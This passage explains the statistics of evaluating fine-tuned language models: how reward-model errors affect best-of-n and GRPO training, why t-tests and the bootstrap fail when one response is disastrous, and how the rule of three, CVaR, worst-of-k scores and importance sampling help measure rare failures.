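The one-in-100-million figure assumes that the reward model ranks the flawed responses last. If the flaw doesn't affect the score, best-of-4 returns flawed responses 1% of the time, the same rate as the base policy. If the flaw raises the score, perhaps because dangerous answers sound more confident, best-of-n returns them more often, as in the earlier example where best-of-100 returned an overrated response 63% of the time.

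Gui and colleagues found that normally distributed scoring errors can be enough to make best-of-n choose worse responses as $n$ grows, if the errors are largest on the worst responses. Some bad responses then get extremely high scores by chance, and a larger $n$ makes best-of-n more likely to pick one. In one of their simulations, best-of-n did worse than choosing at random. Quality also declined as $n$ grew in a case where ranking accuracy was 83%.

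When a model is trained for expected reward, the size of a scoring error also matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in a response's score multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing that response, rather than an accurately scored one, by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$. If a response worth −100 gets a score of 0 and β is 10, those odds are about 22,000 times what they should be. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the damage if their errors are independent, but not if they all miss the same flaw.

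No matter how wrong the scores are, win-rate training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ in either direction. Similarly, best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base policy.

A judge that passes a test before training can still miss differences that matter during training. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trained a simulated lunar lander to touch down on the left half of the pad, using only an AI judge's rankings of written descriptions of its flights. Before training, the judge chose a left landing over a right one in 98% of pairs. But early in training almost every flight ended in a crash, and the descriptions left out the lander's speed, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. By the end of all five training runs, the lander crashed on every flight.

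Yu then added speed and leg contact to the descriptions. The new policies landed in 27% of flights, crashed in 30%, and ran out of time in the rest. Policies trained on perfectly accurate comparisons landed in 92% of flights.

### How GRPO treats a large loss

Developers may supply numerical rewards to a training method that then discards much of the information about their size. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoning model, is an important example. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

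$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

GRPO training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the group size determines which metric the training objective resembles. In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so GRPO maximises the win rate against the policy that generated the group. That policy changes during training, so it is not usually the base policy. In a very large group, GRPO instead maximises the gain in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on that prompt. Without the division, the reward part of the objective is ordinary expected reward.

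Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can hide how bad a failure is. If seven of eight responses have equal rewards and the eighth is worse, the eighth gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether it is 1 point or 100 points worse. Training also cannot directly penalise a response that it never samples, and a response with a probability of one in 1,000 appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight.

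### When the same action can succeed or fail

Yu gives a simple case in which training on comparisons favours the worse action. A safe action always gets a reward of 0. A risky action gets 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. With any failure reward below −9, the average would be negative and the win rate would still be 90%. A software agent faces this kind of choice if a command usually saves time but occasionally deletes important files.

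GRPO can make the same mistake even though it receives the numerical rewards. Suppose a group of eight contains four safe actions and four risky ones. The table shows the average advantage of the risky actions after subtracting the group mean, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Failures in the group | How often this happens | Average GRPO advantage of risky actions | Without the division |
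| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| One | 29% | −0.31 | −2.13 |
| Two or more | 5% | −0.55 | −4.94 |
| Average over all groups | | +0.54 | −0.55 |

A failure increases the group's standard deviation, so GRPO divides by a larger number when a large loss occurs. Groups without a failure then have too much influence, and training favours the risky action. Larger groups reduce this problem because nearly all of them contain some failures. In a group of 50 safe and 50 risky actions, the risky ones have an average GRPO advantage of about −0.10, which correctly favours the safe action.

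Yu tested several training methods on small simulated problems with five possible actions, using groups of eight and running each method 20 times. The table shows the number of runs in which the final policy chose the action with the highest average reward.

| Problem | Comparisons only | GRPO | Rewards not divided by the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normally distributed noise | 20 | 20 | 20 |
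| Heavy-tailed noise | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| All rewards multiplied by 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| One action wins 90% of comparisons but has a lower average | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Training on comparisons and GRPO both succeeded in every run of the first three problems and failed in every run of the last. Training on rewards without GRPO's division solved the last problem in every run, but was less reliable when the noise was heavy-tailed or the rewards were very large, probably because a few early results could change the policy drastically. Developers can avoid the problem with very large rewards by dividing all rewards by one constant chosen before training. Unlike GRPO's divisor, this constant doesn't grow when a group contains a very bad response, so a 20-point loss still counts 20 times as much as a 1-point gain.

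## Testing the difference on a finite sample

On 200 prompts, the example's fine-tuned policy has a win rate of 60% and a mean paired difference of −0.295 points. Another 200 prompts would give somewhat different figures, so an evaluator has to estimate how much of each result could be due to the particular prompts sampled. Standard methods do this well for the win rate, but one very bad response can make them uninformative or misleading for the mean.

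### The paired t-test with and without the disaster

The usual test of a mean difference is the paired t-test. It divides the mean by its standard error, which estimates how much the mean would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another:

$$t=\frac{\hat D}{s/\sqrt n}\qquad\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\hat D)^2$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the true mean difference were zero. With 200 prompts, t must be beyond about ±1.97 for a p-value below 0.05. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, recommends this test for continuous, roughly normal scores on more than 30 examples. The test relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages over large samples are approximately normal.

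The table shows what happens in the example as the worst loss grows and the other 199 differences stay the same.

| Worst loss (points) | Mean difference | Standard error | t | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.200 | 0.069 | 2.88 | 0.004 |
| 10 | +0.155 | 0.086 | 1.80 | 0.07 |
| 100 | −0.295 | 0.506 | −0.58 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | −4.795 | 5.00 | −0.96 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | −49.795 | 50.00 | −0.996 | 0.32 |

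With a worst loss of 1 point, the test gives good evidence of improvement. A worst loss of 9 points brings t below 1.97, although the mean is still +0.16. With a worst loss of 100 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean (a range from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests) runs from −1.29 to +0.70, so the test doesn't show whether the policy got better or worse.

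The last two rows are odd at first sight, because the mean has collapsed and the p-value is still above 0.3. If $L$ is the worst loss, the differences add up to $41-L$ and their squares to $199+L^2$. Substituting these into the formula for t gives

$$t=\frac{41-L}{\sqrt{L^2+0.41L+191.6}}$$

When $L$ is very large, the numerator is close to $-L$ and the denominator is close to $L$, so $t$ approaches −1 without passing it. A huge loss lowers the mean by $L/200$ but also raises the standard error to about $L/200$. The limit is −1 for any number of prompts and any mix of ordinary wins and losses.

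In a t-test, one terrible response can erase the evidence of an improvement, but it takes several to show that the mean fell. With $k$ equal losses, t approaches $-\sqrt{k(n-1)/(n-k)}$ as the losses grow, and this limit first passes −1.97 when $k$ is 4. If the losses are 100 points each, it takes five.

### What the bootstrap does with one bad response

Many evaluators estimate the standard error with the bootstrap instead of a formula. A computer draws 200 differences at random from the 200 observed, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates their mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the resampled means is the estimate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a bootstrap interval for the mean difference with every paired test.

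A resample omits the very bad response with probability $(1-1/200)^{200}$, or about 37%. Other resamples contain it once, twice or more.

| Copies of the very bad response | Share of resamples | Typical mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.7% | +0.21 |
| 1 | 36.9% | −0.30 |
| 2 | 18.4% | −0.80 |
| 3 | 6.1% | −1.30 |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | −1.80 or lower |

The resampled means fall into separate clumps half a point apart, and the middle 95% of them run from about −1.4 to +0.3. The means are positive in 37% of resamples because that is the chance of leaving out the one very bad response, which is close to $1/e$ in any large sample. It is not the probability that fine-tuning helped. The percentage would be the same if the response had lost by 100,000 points, or if there were 20,000 prompts and still one failure that outweighed the policy's lead on the rest.

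Resampling also cannot produce a loss worse than the worst one observed. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) lists this among the cases where the bootstrap fails, along with the case where the sample contains no rare events.

The extreme case of this problem is a distribution with infinite variance. *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Athreya, 1987) showed that for a class of such distributions, the bootstrap's result depends on the particular sample, however large that sample is. *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) found that in these cases a few extreme values determine the result. If rewards are bounded above and below, their variance is finite and the bootstrap does become accurate as the sample grows, but only once the sample contains many failures.

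The bootstrap is unreliable on small tests even without disasters. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and bounded scores. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and Arawjo strongly advises against them at that size. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages because the central limit theorem gives the standard error directly. This is reasonable for scores between 0 and 1, but in the example it means returning to the t-test and its limit of −1.

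### Why a better method would need a bound

No method can solve this problem without further assumptions, as Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a modern version of the result. If scores have no upper or lower limit, and a method gives a valid 95% confidence interval for the mean of every distribution that has a mean, then the interval must contain any given number at least 95% of the time, whatever the true distribution, so its average length is infinite.

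The proof adds a rare failure to a policy whose true mean difference is +0.2. The second policy is identical except that one response in a million loses 1.2 million points, which lowers its true mean difference to about −1. In a test of 200 prompts, the failure has only a 0.02% chance of appearing, so the two policies almost always produce the same data. An interval that contains −1 in 95% of tests of the second policy must therefore also contain −1 in at least 94.98% of tests of the first. Making the failure rarer and the loss larger closes the gap between 94.98% and 95%. Changing the size of the loss gives the same result for any other negative number, and a rare, enormous gain gives it for positive numbers.

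The t-test always gives an interval of finite length, so it must be badly wrong for some distributions. Suppose a fine-tuned policy wins by 1 point on 60% of ordinary prompts and loses by 1 point on the other 40%, but loses by 1,000 points on one prompt in 5,001. Its true mean difference is zero. About 96% of 200-prompt samples contain none of the 1,000-point losses, and the t-test reports a significant improvement in roughly 79% of all samples. A two-sided test at the 5% level should do so in 2.5%.

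According to *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems* (Romano, 2004), the t-test's worst-case false positive rate is 100% at every sample size for most broad families of distributions. Romano also proves that the test becomes reliable in large samples under a weak condition that, roughly, limits how much extreme values can contribute. Assuming this condition is usually harmless, but it is hard to defend in the example, where one response accounts for 98% of the sum of squares.

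### What a bound makes possible

The win rate averages credits between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval for the average of $n$ independent values that all lie between $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{average}\;\pm\;(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05. With 200 prompts and $b-a=1$, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the interval for the example's win rate runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. The interval excludes 50% and requires no assumption about the size of the losses.

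The same formula works for the mean if rewards have known limits, but the interval can be far too wide to use. If rewards run from −100 to 0, paired differences can range from −100 to +100, and the margin on 200 prompts is 19.2 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 1.8 million prompts. If rewards run from 1 to 10 instead, the margin on 200 prompts is 1.7 points.

*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that Hoeffding's interval is often wider than necessary. Empirical Bernstein intervals can be narrower because they use the observed spread of the data. Gaffke's interval is a more recent option, and *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that it is as narrow as possible in large samples, by several measures. Both still need the limits in advance, and neither can rule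 out rare failures that the sample missed.

If gains have a limit but losses do not, an evaluator can show that the mean fell but never that it rose. Suppose no response can beat the base response by more than 1 point. If the true mean difference were zero or higher, losses of 10,000 points could occur on at most one prompt in 10,001, because otherwise they would outweigh the largest possible gains. A test of 200 prompts would then include such a loss at most 2% of the time. Seeing even one is therefore evidence that the mean fell, which the t-test misses. The example's 100-point loss is not such evidence, because losses of that size could occur on about two in every 200 prompts even if the mean had not fallen.

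A finite sample can't support the reverse conclusion, because a failure that hasn't yet appeared could have an arbitrarily low reward. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) makes the same argument in the opposite direction, for rewards that have a minimum but no maximum.

### Intervals and tests for the win rate

Evaluators who count wins and losses can get a tighter interval than Hoeffding's by using the Wilson interval, which contains the true win rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. For 120 wins out of 200, it runs from 53.1% to 66.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for scores of 0 or 1 on small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem captured the true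 value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the standard interval shrinks to a single point, even though the true value is still uncertain.

The matching test is the sign test, which computes the probability that 200 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 120 to 80. The exact p-value is 0.006, and the normal approximation gives 0.005. Either is strong evidence that the fine-tuned policy wins more often than it loses.

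Statistical software offers other paired tests, and on the example's data they disagree dramatically.

| Test | p-value if the worst loss is 1 point | p-value if it is 100 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired t-test | 0.004 | 0.56 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.006 | above 0.99 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Sign test | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The sign-flip test, which is included in *evalci*, randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. With a 100-point loss, almost every total is near +100 or −100, further from zero than the observed −59. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of gains and losses. The very bad response gets rank 200 and the others share an average rank of 100, so it counts as much as two ordinary losses, whether the loss is 100 points or a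 million.

Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two systems on numerical scores in small evaluations, with the sign test as a more cautious alternative. This is sensible on bounded scales. But an evaluator who used numerical scores to capture severity, and then let the software choose the test, could get a p-value of 0.006 for improvement, with no indication that one response was disastrous.

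The win rate counts each tie as half a win, whereas the sign test drops ties. Suppose the fine-tuned policy wins on 60 prompts, loses on 40 and ties on 100. Its win rate is 55%. On the 100 decided prompts, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.057 in its exact form and 0.046 with the normal approximation, so only the approximate result is significant at the 5% level. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar case among seven close pairs of models, where one pair had a p-value of 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. It is best to choose the test before seeing the results, and not to draw strong conclusions from a p-value so close to the threshold.

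Hoeffding's interval works with half-wins because they lie between 0 and 1. The standard error formula for a proportion, $\sqrt{\hat W(1-\hat W)/n}$, does not suit them because it assumes that every comparison is either a win or a loss. In the tied example it gives a standard error of 3.5 points, while calculating it from the actual spread of wins, half-wins and losses gives 2.5. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models had applied the same formula to fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

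### Win rates computed from a normal formula

None of these methods can rescue a win rate that nobody counted. Written with the two policies' mean rewards and standard deviations, the formula that Haque and colleagues used instead of counting wins is

$$\text{"win rate"}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar r-\bar r_0}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If every base response in the 200-prompt example scores 0, the combined standard deviation is 7.15 and the formula gives 48%, although the fine-tuned policy actually wins 60% of the time.

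The very bad response causes the error by making the mean negative and the standard deviation much larger. The formula's result is an equally poor measure of severity, since it falls only to 47% as the worst loss grows without limit, for the same reason that t stops at −1. A reader would conclude that the two policies are nearly equal, although one wins clearly more often and has also produced a disastrous response.

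The formula's "win rate" adds no information to the significance test that the study also reports. Haque and colleagues tested each mean difference with a z-test, which is nearly the same as a t-test at this sample size. Their confidence intervals match the version for two separate samples, in which the fraction inside $\Phi$ is the z-score divided by $\sqrt{200}$. The "win rate" can therefore be calculated from the z-score and the sample size. The scores for both policies came from the same 200 prompts, so Haque and colleagues could have counted the wins directly. Pairing the scores would probably also have narrowed the confidence intervals for the mean differences.

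### Prompts that are not independent

All these intervals and tests assume that each prompt is a separate draw from the population of interest. Many test sets break this assumption by including several versions of one question or several questions about one text.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's accuracy varied across repeated draws of 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but in the second they contained the true accuracy only 51% of the time.

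The classical correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. Suppose the example's 200 prompts were really 40 questions in five versions each, with a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the win rate would grow by almost half, and an approximate 95% interval would run from 49.9% to 70.1%. The evidence of a majority preference would no longer be significant.

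The correlation varies a lot between test sets. It was about 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template, but typically 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Miller estimates the correction from the test results, using clustered standard errors. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

That approach needs a reasonable number of sources. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were also too narrow on small tests. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a set of ten, the intervals contained the true accuracy 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation estimated from other questions worked better, and those intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated tests.

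Evaluators should also account for dependence between very bad responses. Five losses of 100 points would be enough for a significant t-test if they came from unrelated prompts, but would be closer to a single observation if they came from paraphrases of one prompt. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

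Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't increase the number of independent prompts. If each policy gives five responses to each of 200 prompts, there are 25 comparisons per prompt and 5,000 in total. Using $n = 5{,}000$ in Hoeffding's formula would give a margin of 1.9 points. But the average credit on each prompt should count as one observation, so $n$ is still 200 and the margin is still 9.6 points. Sood similarly warns that reusing the same responses in many pairs makes simple intervals for a proportion look too precise.

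### When to remove an outlier

Deleting the very bad response would make the example's t-test result look strong, with t = 2.96 and p = 0.003 on the remaining 199 prompts. A common rule automatically removes any score more than three standard deviations from the mean. This response's score is almost 14 below, so the rule would delete it without anyone reading the response. But an extreme score is not in itself a reason to remove a response.

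When a response gets a very low reward, the evaluator has to read it and check how it was scored. If the scorer crashed, misread the format or scored the wrong text, the low reward is a measurement error. The evaluator should then score the response again or, if that isn't possible, drop the prompt for both policies.

A very bad response should stay in the sample if the policy really produced it and the score is fair. This holds even if the response was an unlucky draw, because users will face the same randomness, and even if the prompt was unusual, as long as real users send prompts like it. A prompt that doesn't belong in the test, such as a corrupted file, can be removed, but someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide.

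Whether a bad response is a real failure can depend on how people will use the model. Suppose a length limit cut off an answer just before a vital safety warning. If the limit exists only in the test, the evaluator should run the prompt again without it. If the released product has the same limit, the failure is real.

Evaluators should apply the same checks to both policies, and to very high scores as well as very low ones. An evaluator who checks only the scores that hurt the fine-tuned policy will correct the errors that count against it and keep those in its favour, which biases the comparison even if every correction is right.

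## Estimating how often very bad responses occur

A failure affects either metric only if it appears in the sample. Suppose the fine-tuned policy gives a very bad response on 0.2% of prompts, which is about the rate at which 100-point failures cancel its ordinary gain. A sample of 200 responses has a $0.998^{200}$, or 67%, chance of containing no such failure. The mean paired difference is then near +0.20, although its true value is about zero. Another 27% of samples contain exactly one failure, which puts the mean near −0.30. These errors cancel over many evaluations, but an evaluator usually runs only one, which will overestimate the policy about two-thirds of the time.

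Seeing one failure doesn't give a precise estimate of the rate either. If one of 200 responses fails, an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.01% to 2.8%. At 100 points per failure, that is an expected loss of 0.01 to 2.8 points per response, which could be negligible or more than ten times the ordinary gain.

It is just as hard to tell whether fine-tuning made failures more common. In the 200-prompt example, only the fine-tuned policy failed, but one failure against none is no evidence of a difference. Even if there were no prompts where only the base policy failed, there would have to be at least six where only the fine-tuned policy failed for the sign test to give a p-value below 0.05.

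### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures at all, the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent responses contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5%, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

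If a test finds no very bad responses, then at 95% confidence the evaluator can rule out any rate high enough that such a result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Responses without a failure | Highest rate left open | Expected loss at that rate, at 100 points per failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| 300 | 1% | 1 point |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

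A test of 200 responses with no failures therefore cannot rule out an expected loss of 1.5 points, compared with an ordinary gain of 0.2. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.2% takes about 1,500 responses with no failures. If one response is a failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the evaluator needs about 2,400 responses.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using the rule to assign frequencies to side effects can make an unobserved one look more common than it is. Likewise, if a test of 200 responses finds no very bad ones, 1.5% is an upper limit on the policy's failure rate, not an estimate of it.

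The limit is also too low if the test breaks the rule's assumptions. If the scorer detects only half of all failures and finds none in 200 responses, the limit should be 3%. If the 200 prompts are 40 questions in five versions each, and a question triggers the failure in all of its versions or in none, there are only 40 trials and the limit should be about 7%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports the claim that a policy's failure rate is only half of some feared rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, such a result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For that ratio to reach ten, Kaur's formula requires about 4,600 prompts with no failures.

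Finding a single failure can be evidence that a policy has the lower of two possible failure rates. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours 0.5% by about seven to one, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by only about 1.5 to one.

### Averaging the worst responses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average of the lowest 5% of scores. In the example, the lowest 10 of the 200 paired differences are one loss of 100 points and nine losses of 1 point, so the 5% CVaR is −109/10, or −10.9. If the 100-point loss had been a 1-point loss, the CVaR would be −1.

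Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use an equivalent formula based on the cutoff $q$, the score at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ ends:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=q-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q-r,\,0)\big]$$

In the example, $q$ is −1. Only one of the 200 differences is below this cutoff, by 99 points, so the average shortfall is 99/200, or 0.495. Dividing by 0.05 gives 9.9, and subtracting that from −1 gives −10.9 again.

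The result depends heavily on the chosen fraction.

| Worst fraction | Number of prompts | CVaR of the paired differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1 | −100 |
| 1% | 2 | −50.5 |
| 5% | 10 | −10.9 |
| 10% | 20 | −5.95 |
| 100% | 200 | −0.295 |

The evaluator should therefore choose the fraction before seeing the data. At 5%, each extra point of loss on the worst prompt lowers CVaR 20 times as much as it lowers the mean. This makes an observed failure easy to see, but it doesn't help detect one that the sample missed. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, the true 5% CVaR is about −5. A sample of 200 prompts will usually contain either no failures, which gives an estimate of −1, or one failure, which gives −10.9.

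CVaR is usually computed on one policy's own rewards, not on paired differences, and the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose each policy answers the same 200 prompts and gives one response worth −100, on different prompts, while every other response scores 0. Both policies have a 5% CVaR of −10, which correctly shows that neither has worse failures than the other. The paired differences also have a 5% CVaR of −10, because the worst 5% of differences includes the new failure but not the one that fine-tuning removed. To find out whether the worst responses got worse, an evaluator should compare the two policies' CVaRs. With a learned reward model, though, paired differences are safer because they cancel the model's arbitrary constant for each prompt.

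Bourigault and colleagues show that CVaR also reduces to a function of the mean when the share of scores below the maximum is smaller than the chosen fraction. The worst fraction then contains every imperfect score, and the rest of it is perfect scores. For a policy that answers 98% of questions correctly, the 5% CVaR is (0.98 − 0.95)/0.05, or 0.6, which depends only on the accuracy.

### Sampling the same prompt repeatedly

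An evaluator can also look for rare failures by collecting more responses to each prompt. How much this helps depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If every response has a 0.2% chance of being a failure, whatever the prompt, an evaluator who collects ten responses to each of 200 prompts will miss the problem only 2% of the time. If the policy always fails on 0.2% of prompts and never on the others, the extra responses don't help, and the evaluator will still miss the problem 67% of the time.

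Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that many failures are of the first kind. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and collected each model's favoured response and 10,000 random responses to each request. Llama 3.1 8B's favoured response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its random responses was harmful for 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. A model judge classified the responses, and its mistakes matter with so many samples. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

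A few samples per prompt are not enough to estimate how often very bad responses occur. If the failure rate is 0.2% per response, three samples will include a failure for only 0.6% of prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt, but its goal is 95% agreement with the majority verdict on 20 responses, which counts a prompt as safe even if nine of them are harmful. A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched that verdict for 92.5% of prompts. Making responses less random is no substitute for taking more samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% in one small model even at the least random setting.

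The worst-of-$k$ score is the lowest score among $k$ responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) computes it from 60 medical cases that each model answered ten times. For every $k$ from 1 to 10, the researchers drew $k$ of the ten scores for each case, kept the lowest and averaged the results.

The expected worst-of-$k$ score never rises as $k$ grows, so scores are comparable only at the same $k$. If 0.2% of responses score −100 and the rest score 0, the expected worst-of-$k$ score is −0.2 at $k = 1$, −2.0 at $k = 10$ and −18 at $k = 100$.

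HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, was an early large test of this kind, with 5,000 health conversations and scoring rubrics written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, the best models had doubled their average score within a year, yet their worst-case performance was still a third lower. This large drop alone doesn't show how many of the worst responses would have harmed someone, because a response can lose points for leaving out useful details as well as for giving dangerous advice.

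### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used repeated sampling to test recent models on questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

Kelly and colleagues start from the chance that $k$ answers to a prompt are all correct. For answers scored 0 or 1 this is the worst-of-$k$ score, because the lowest of $k$ scores is 1 only if every answer is right. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the estimate is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no error:

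$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{6}{k}$$

If five of six answers to a prompt are correct, a single answer chosen at random has an 83% chance of being correct, but the chance that four chosen at random are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. The primary measure of reliability requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in all.

| Model | One answer correct | Four answers to a prompt all correct | All 16 answers in a family correct |
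| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 percentage points in how often they get a single answer right, and by 29.4 points in how often they get all 16 answers in a family right. The second gap is larger partly because 16 answers give 16 chances to fail. If each model's errors were independent and equally likely on every answer, Astra would get all 16 right 70% of the time and Opus 23%. The real figures are higher because the errors cluster on particular prompts.

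Across the models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, which a single answer would have revealed. The other half came from prompts that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which a single answer can easily miss.

Changing the wording or the picture slightly also exposed errors. Among the 12 best models, most prompt families with any error had errors on only one of their four prompts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, while the other three caused few errors. An evaluator who used only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

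Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. The test also counts every error equally, so it measures how often a model fails but not how serious the failures are.

### Importance sampling

Direct sampling requires many responses when failures are very rare. If one in 10,000 responses is a failure, a sample of 500 contains no failures 95% of the time. Several methods published in 2026 need fewer samples because they concentrate sampling on the part of the distribution where failures occur, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

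Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weight each failure by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce that response. If $\pi$ is the original policy, $\tilde\pi$ the altered one and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate on a prompt is

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

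Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses, the altered model fails once in ten, and every failure is 1,000 times less likely under the original. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model contains about 50 failures, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. Each of the 50 failures counts as 0.001, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of that rate.

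The weights are rarely so even in practice. If a failure is fairly common in the original model but rare in the altered one, it gets a huge weight when it does appear, and one response again dominates the average. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the altered model that should give the least variable estimates.

On the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct ones. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and 500 weighted samples were enough for rates near one in 10,000. But 10,000 direct samples are too few to check much smaller estimates, some of which are far below one in a million, because they would usually contain no failure.

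The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors affect its estimates. It estimates the failure rate on one prompt at a time, and that rate may be a poor guide to the rate on a slightly different prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without changing their meaning, the estimated rate sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

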